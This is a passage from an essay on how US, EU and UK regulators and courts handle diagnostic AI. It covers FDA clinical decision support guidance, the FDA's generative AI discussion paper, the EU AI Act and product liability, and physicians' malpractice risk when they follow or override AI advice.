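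The manufacturer of a diagnostic AI tool must show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need a full application for approval. Most AI tools take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the tool is about as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Neither route includes a general duty to explain each output.

A developer whose software works only from records and guidelines has a choice. She can let doctors review the basis for its recommendations and skip FDA review, or keep the basis to herself and go through it. For exempt software, the law therefore accepts an explanation instead of evidence of safety that a regulator has checked. (The exemption doesn't cover software in the highest risk class, and the government can withdraw it from software that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.)

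"Basis" here covers more than the reason for one output. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it, on which patients and with what results. Nearly all of this concerns the tool in general and resembles what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation. The FDA also wants the doctor to see relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data, and says it helps to see how the software applied its logic to that patient.

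One example in the FDA's guidance is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and published summary results. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't see exactly which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendations.

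The last of these is close to an explanation of a particular output. But the guidance has no test of faithfulness, so a developer could offer a SHAP list that looks sensible but doesn't reflect what the model did. The FDA suggests that some developers test usability, which would show whether doctors understand the list but not whether it is accurate.

The exemption also assumes that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and then use her own judgement. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see heat maps highlighting the wrong part of an X-ray, and on average they kept following the biased model. The assumption is more reasonable for simple software. If a program warns that two drugs interact, the doctor can check the warning against the drugs' labels. She can't do the same with a model that combines 40 variables in her patient's record, even if she knows what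 all 40 are.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington, a law firm that advises device makers, points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that many existing policies remain, and doesn't consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift.

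The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version clearly treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer rather than a list of options. The FDA has removed that wording. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it doesn't plan to enforce the device rules. But software that issues a specific diagnosis still formally fails the recommendations criterion, and FDA Law Blog finds the combination a bit confusing.

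In one FDA example, software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may show a doctor only one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This depends on the software being right about the alternatives, and the FDA will not have checked how often it is. When the software is wrong, the doctor has no other diagnosis to compare with the one it shows.

Still, the old preference for lists wasn't obviously safer, since radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues often followed the first choice on a list of five when it was wrong.

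The new guidance is stricter about urgent decisions. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task allows independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for it. The FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours is a device, as is software that analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis and raises an alarm.

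Requiring evidence of safety is sensible here, since a doctor in an emergency can't make much use of an explanation. The guidance cites automation bias as a further reason, because people rely on machines more when they are in a hurry. The guidance isn't binding, so a company may take a different approach if it believes that doing so satisfies the statute.

### Examining language models like doctors

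The FDA set out its early thinking on language models in an August 2026 discussion paper. Its page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Generative models are hard to test in the usual way. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that users can type in anything, similar questions can get different answers, and the product can change when another company updates the underlying model. Nobody can test every possible conversation, just as nobody tests a medical student on every possible patient. The FDA is considering a system similar to medical training, with examinations, supervised practice and reassessment.

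How much evidence a product needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, repeats some of the FDA paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the product only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't change that.

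A product would first undergo benchmark tests in up to ten areas of competence, including recognising emergencies, knowing current guidelines, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. False confidence would count as a safety failure. None of the ten areas Innolitics lists covers whether the product's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone.

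A high examination score wouldn't be enough, since misleading hints sharply reduced the models' accuracy in Afolabi and colleagues' study. The proposed robustness tests include rewording questions and reordering the information, and misleading hints would be a natural addition. The paper also notes that a model may have seen a public benchmark during training, which would inflate its score.

After the benchmarks would come what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, in one or more of five forms:

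- tests on data from past patients
- running the product in a clinic while hiding its outputs from staff
- conversations with actors playing patients
- clinicians' assessments of its work on real cases
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA might not require a prospective study in every case. Without one, nobody would know before release whether patients do better when doctors use the product.

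The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitored their products more closely after release. They could repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drops in performance. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The company sells services to device makers and has lobbied for the change since 2024, but the history of Epic's sepsis model supports its point that early figures can be a poor guide to performance in later use.

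The drawback is that patients are exposed to the product's mistakes while the company collects the evidence. Some mistakes, such as wrongly clearing a melanoma, take a long time to discover. Reviewing a sample of outputs helps only if the reviewers can see what the software missed, and the sample may need to include hundreds of severe cases to show that such errors are rare.

The FDA may not go through with it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has offered before to trade early evidence for later monitoring, but in her experience has been reluctant to do so. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away, and the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative products are devices.

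### The responses by November

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences but wants the scheme refined. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, also called for oversight in proportion to risk.

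That leaves open who would do the monitoring. Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA earlier asked about tracking AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' job, and manufacturers opposed new universal requirements. Relying more on monitoring would make this disagreement more important, because somebody would have to collect the evidence that a product is safe.

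On 13 October the AMA released its own framework for AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. This closely matches the spirit of the Validation View. The framework is not binding, but it proposes that each party be accountable according to its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, a dermatologist who can't see how her software works would be less accountable for its hidden faults than its manufacturer.

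A new California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public Trust* (2026). In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft PATIENT AI Act on 29 October that would streamline oversight and reward the use of AI in health care. In a letter titled *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), the campaign group Stand for Health Freedom urges Congress to add a duty to tell patients when AI materially influences a diagnosis and a right to refuse autonomous AI services.

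### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that doctors can review. If a manufacturer intends its software for diagnosis, the software is a medical device, whether or not it explains its output.

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, with extra time for some older devices. It requires clinical evidence, reliable and repeatable performance, and monitoring after sale. Software that informs diagnostic decisions needs assessment by an outside body approved by a national authority, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could kill or permanently harm the patient. The regulation doesn't require the software to give a reason for each output.

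The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and will therefore add duties for them. Under Article 13, a tool must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer could argue that a thoroughly documented black box complies.

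Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these tools so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, remain aware of automation bias and override them. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since planted errors in GPT-4o's advice lowered the scores even of physicians who had taken a course on AI.

Article 86, often described as a right to explanation, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects her, and of the decision's main elements. It covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency but not ordinary diagnosis. Even for that software, the hospital owes the explanation to the patient after the decision, while the Explanation View is about what the doctor needs before deciding. The hospital could also describe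 the software's role without saying how it calculated its output.

Patients may have a stronger claim to an explanation under the EU's general data protection law when software decides alone. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person affected must get an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A patient discharged by software without a doctor's involvement could try to rely on the same rule.

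Much of the AI Act does not yet apply to diagnostic tools:

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General data protection law | Decisions by software alone | Since May 2018 |
| Medical Device Regulation | Safety, performance and monitoring | Since May 2021 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Transparency and human oversight of AI medical devices | August 2027 in the Act as adopted; the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 |
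| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations for listed uses, such as emergency triage | August 2026 in the Act as adopted; the proposed delay would postpone the classification it depends on to December 2027 |

On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 don't bind the maker of a melanoma tool in December 2026, and they may never do so directly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements would apply only through later rules under the device legislation.

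### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, a diagnostic tool must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the MHRA enforces. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. These rules contain no general right to an explanation of a tool's output. The MHRA wrote principles on transparency with the FDA and the Canadian regulator, but they are voluntary. NHS bodies must also follow the NHS's own safety standards.

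Data protection law matters most for software like DERM when it discharges patients on its own. When software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, the patient has the right to be informed about the decision, to challenge it and to have a person review it. Because the decision uses health data, the hospital also needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

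### When a patient sues

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a tool, and a court may later decide whether a doctor was negligent in using it. US courts compare the doctor's conduct with that of a reasonable physician in the same field. A patient who sues must show that the doctor fell short of this standard and that the failure caused the injury. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists medical records, professional guidelines and expert testimony as the usual evidence.

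Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this standard implies for a doctor who gets advice from AI. If the patient comes to harm, the doctor's risk depends mainly on whether she gave standard care:

| | Doctor followed the tool | Doctor overrode the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended standard care | Low risk, since she gave standard care | High risk, since she departed from it |
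| Tool recommended something else | High risk, since she departed from standard care | Low risk, since she gave standard care |

On this analysis, doctors are safest from liability when they use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. That defeats much of the purpose of a tool that might detect something they miss. The legal risk could change as such tools spread, because acting on what they flag may become standard care.

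It is less clear which box the dermatologist is in. There may be no settled practice for a mole that she thinks is harmless but validated software flags as suspicious, so each side's experts could disagree about what a reasonable dermatologist would have done.

Jurors may not judge a doctor's use of AI the way lawyers would. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults read descriptions of a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way, although the legal analysis suggests that it should.

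*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment, presented mock jurors with a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73% of jurors sided with the patient if the AI had detected it, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both versions.

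Both experiments used short written descriptions, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. They show people's first reactions, not what a court would decide. But doctors who fear such reactions may change how they practise.

The biopsy calculation shows how liability could encourage needless biopsies. If the dermatologist's errors are independent of the software's, she disagrees with 82 of its flags per 1,000 moles. Fewer than four of those moles are melanomas, so with a biopsy threshold of 10% she should leave all 82 in place. If she does, the three or four patients with melanoma can each point to a record showing that the software found the cancer and she dismissed it. The other 78 won't know that she spared them a needless biopsy. The legally safer course for her is to biopsy everything the software flags, even when the probability of melanoma is below the threshold.

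To study how such worries affect doctors, Mansi and colleagues asked 19 US physicians to imagine treating a hospital patient with help from an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses, and showed them a mock-up with several kinds of explanation. The physicians wanted to use the tool in ways that would benefit their patients and colleagues, but ambiguity about their legal position would have led them to avoid its outputs. The researchers argue that certain kinds of information could reduce this ambiguity, and that developers should look beyond explanations of the algorithm. Because the study relied on 19 interviews about an imaginary tool, it can show what doctors worry about, but not how often the worry changes their treatment of real patients.

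### Does an explanation protect the doctor?

An explanation could help a clinician in court by giving her something specific to record. Suppose the software flags a mole and she decides to leave it, writing, "Software flagged this lesion, but the heat map is centred on a hair; pattern benign; patient reports no change in 20 years." A jury could see that she considered the warning and had reasons to reject it. If she had written nothing, the patient's lawyer could suggest that she ignored it.

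The same heat map becomes evidence against her if it showed red over an irregular border and she left the mole alone. The lawyer could show the map in court and ask how she missed what the software had highlighted. Everyone there would know by then that the mole was a melanoma, so the map would look much more persuasive than it did in the clinic. It would also be hard to explain to a jury that such maps are often little help in judging whether an output is right.

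She could also be liable if she follows the software. If it cleared the mole but the map was centred on a ruler, and she relied on the output, the record would show that she missed a warning. Without the map, she would have had no such warning. The experiments suggest that many clinicians would miss it, as those in Jabbour's study did, but a jury might expect better of a reasonable physician.

An explanation can therefore increase a doctor's responsibility without improving her ability to catch mistakes. The US exemption could have the same effect. A developer avoids FDA review by enabling the doctor to check the recommendation, and after an injury the developer can argue that checking it was her job.

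Information about reliability may protect the doctor better. When Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors how often the AI was wrong, fewer of them sided with the patient. This makes sense because a jury that hears only "the AI found it" may imagine a tool that is nearly always right. Dismissing a flag looks less careless if jurors know that about five out of six are false alarms. Neither experiment tested whether an explanation would help or hurt the doctor, so the case for either effect still rests on argument.

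The dermatologist's best record would probably include what the software reported, how often it is right on moles like this one, what she saw herself, and what she and the patient decided. She can write most of this without knowing why the software flagged the mole.

### Shifting liability to the manufacturer

The American Medical Association (AMA) will campaign for laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline to follow its recommendation. If a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. Its House of Delegates adopted this policy on 9 November 2026, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

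Protecting doctors who override a tool would remove the pressure on the dermatologist to biopsy every lesion it flags. But blanket protection would also cover a doctor who never looks at the tool's output, and the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study already relied too little on a tool that was more accurate than they were.

The two halves of the policy also leave a gap between them. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses one melanoma in ten even when it works as its maker promised. A doctor who relies on it in one of those cases has not declined its advice, and the product may not be defective. She would be no better protected than she is now, even though she did what defenders of validation recommend.

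Suing the manufacturer can be difficult in the United States. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims against devices with full FDA approval if the claims would impose safety requirements different from the FDA's. That protection generally doesn't cover devices with 510(k) clearance, which include most AI tools. It doesn't cover exempt software either, because exempt software isn't a device. Still, unless Congress or the states change the rules, the patient's lawyer will often find it easier to sue the doctor, whose decisions are in the medical record.

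In Britain, a doctor's usual defence is that a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did, provided that opinion is logically defensible. A patient treated in an NHS hospital normally claims against the trust rather than the doctor. This should make an NHS dermatologist less nervous about overriding DERM than a colleague in private practice, though she still answers to her professional regulator.

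The EU has gone furthest in holding manufacturers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A patient must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is hard with a black-box model. The directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Rebuttal is harder for a company that can't work out why its software classified a melanoma as benign. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to build tools that their engineers can explain, even if doctors never see the explanation.
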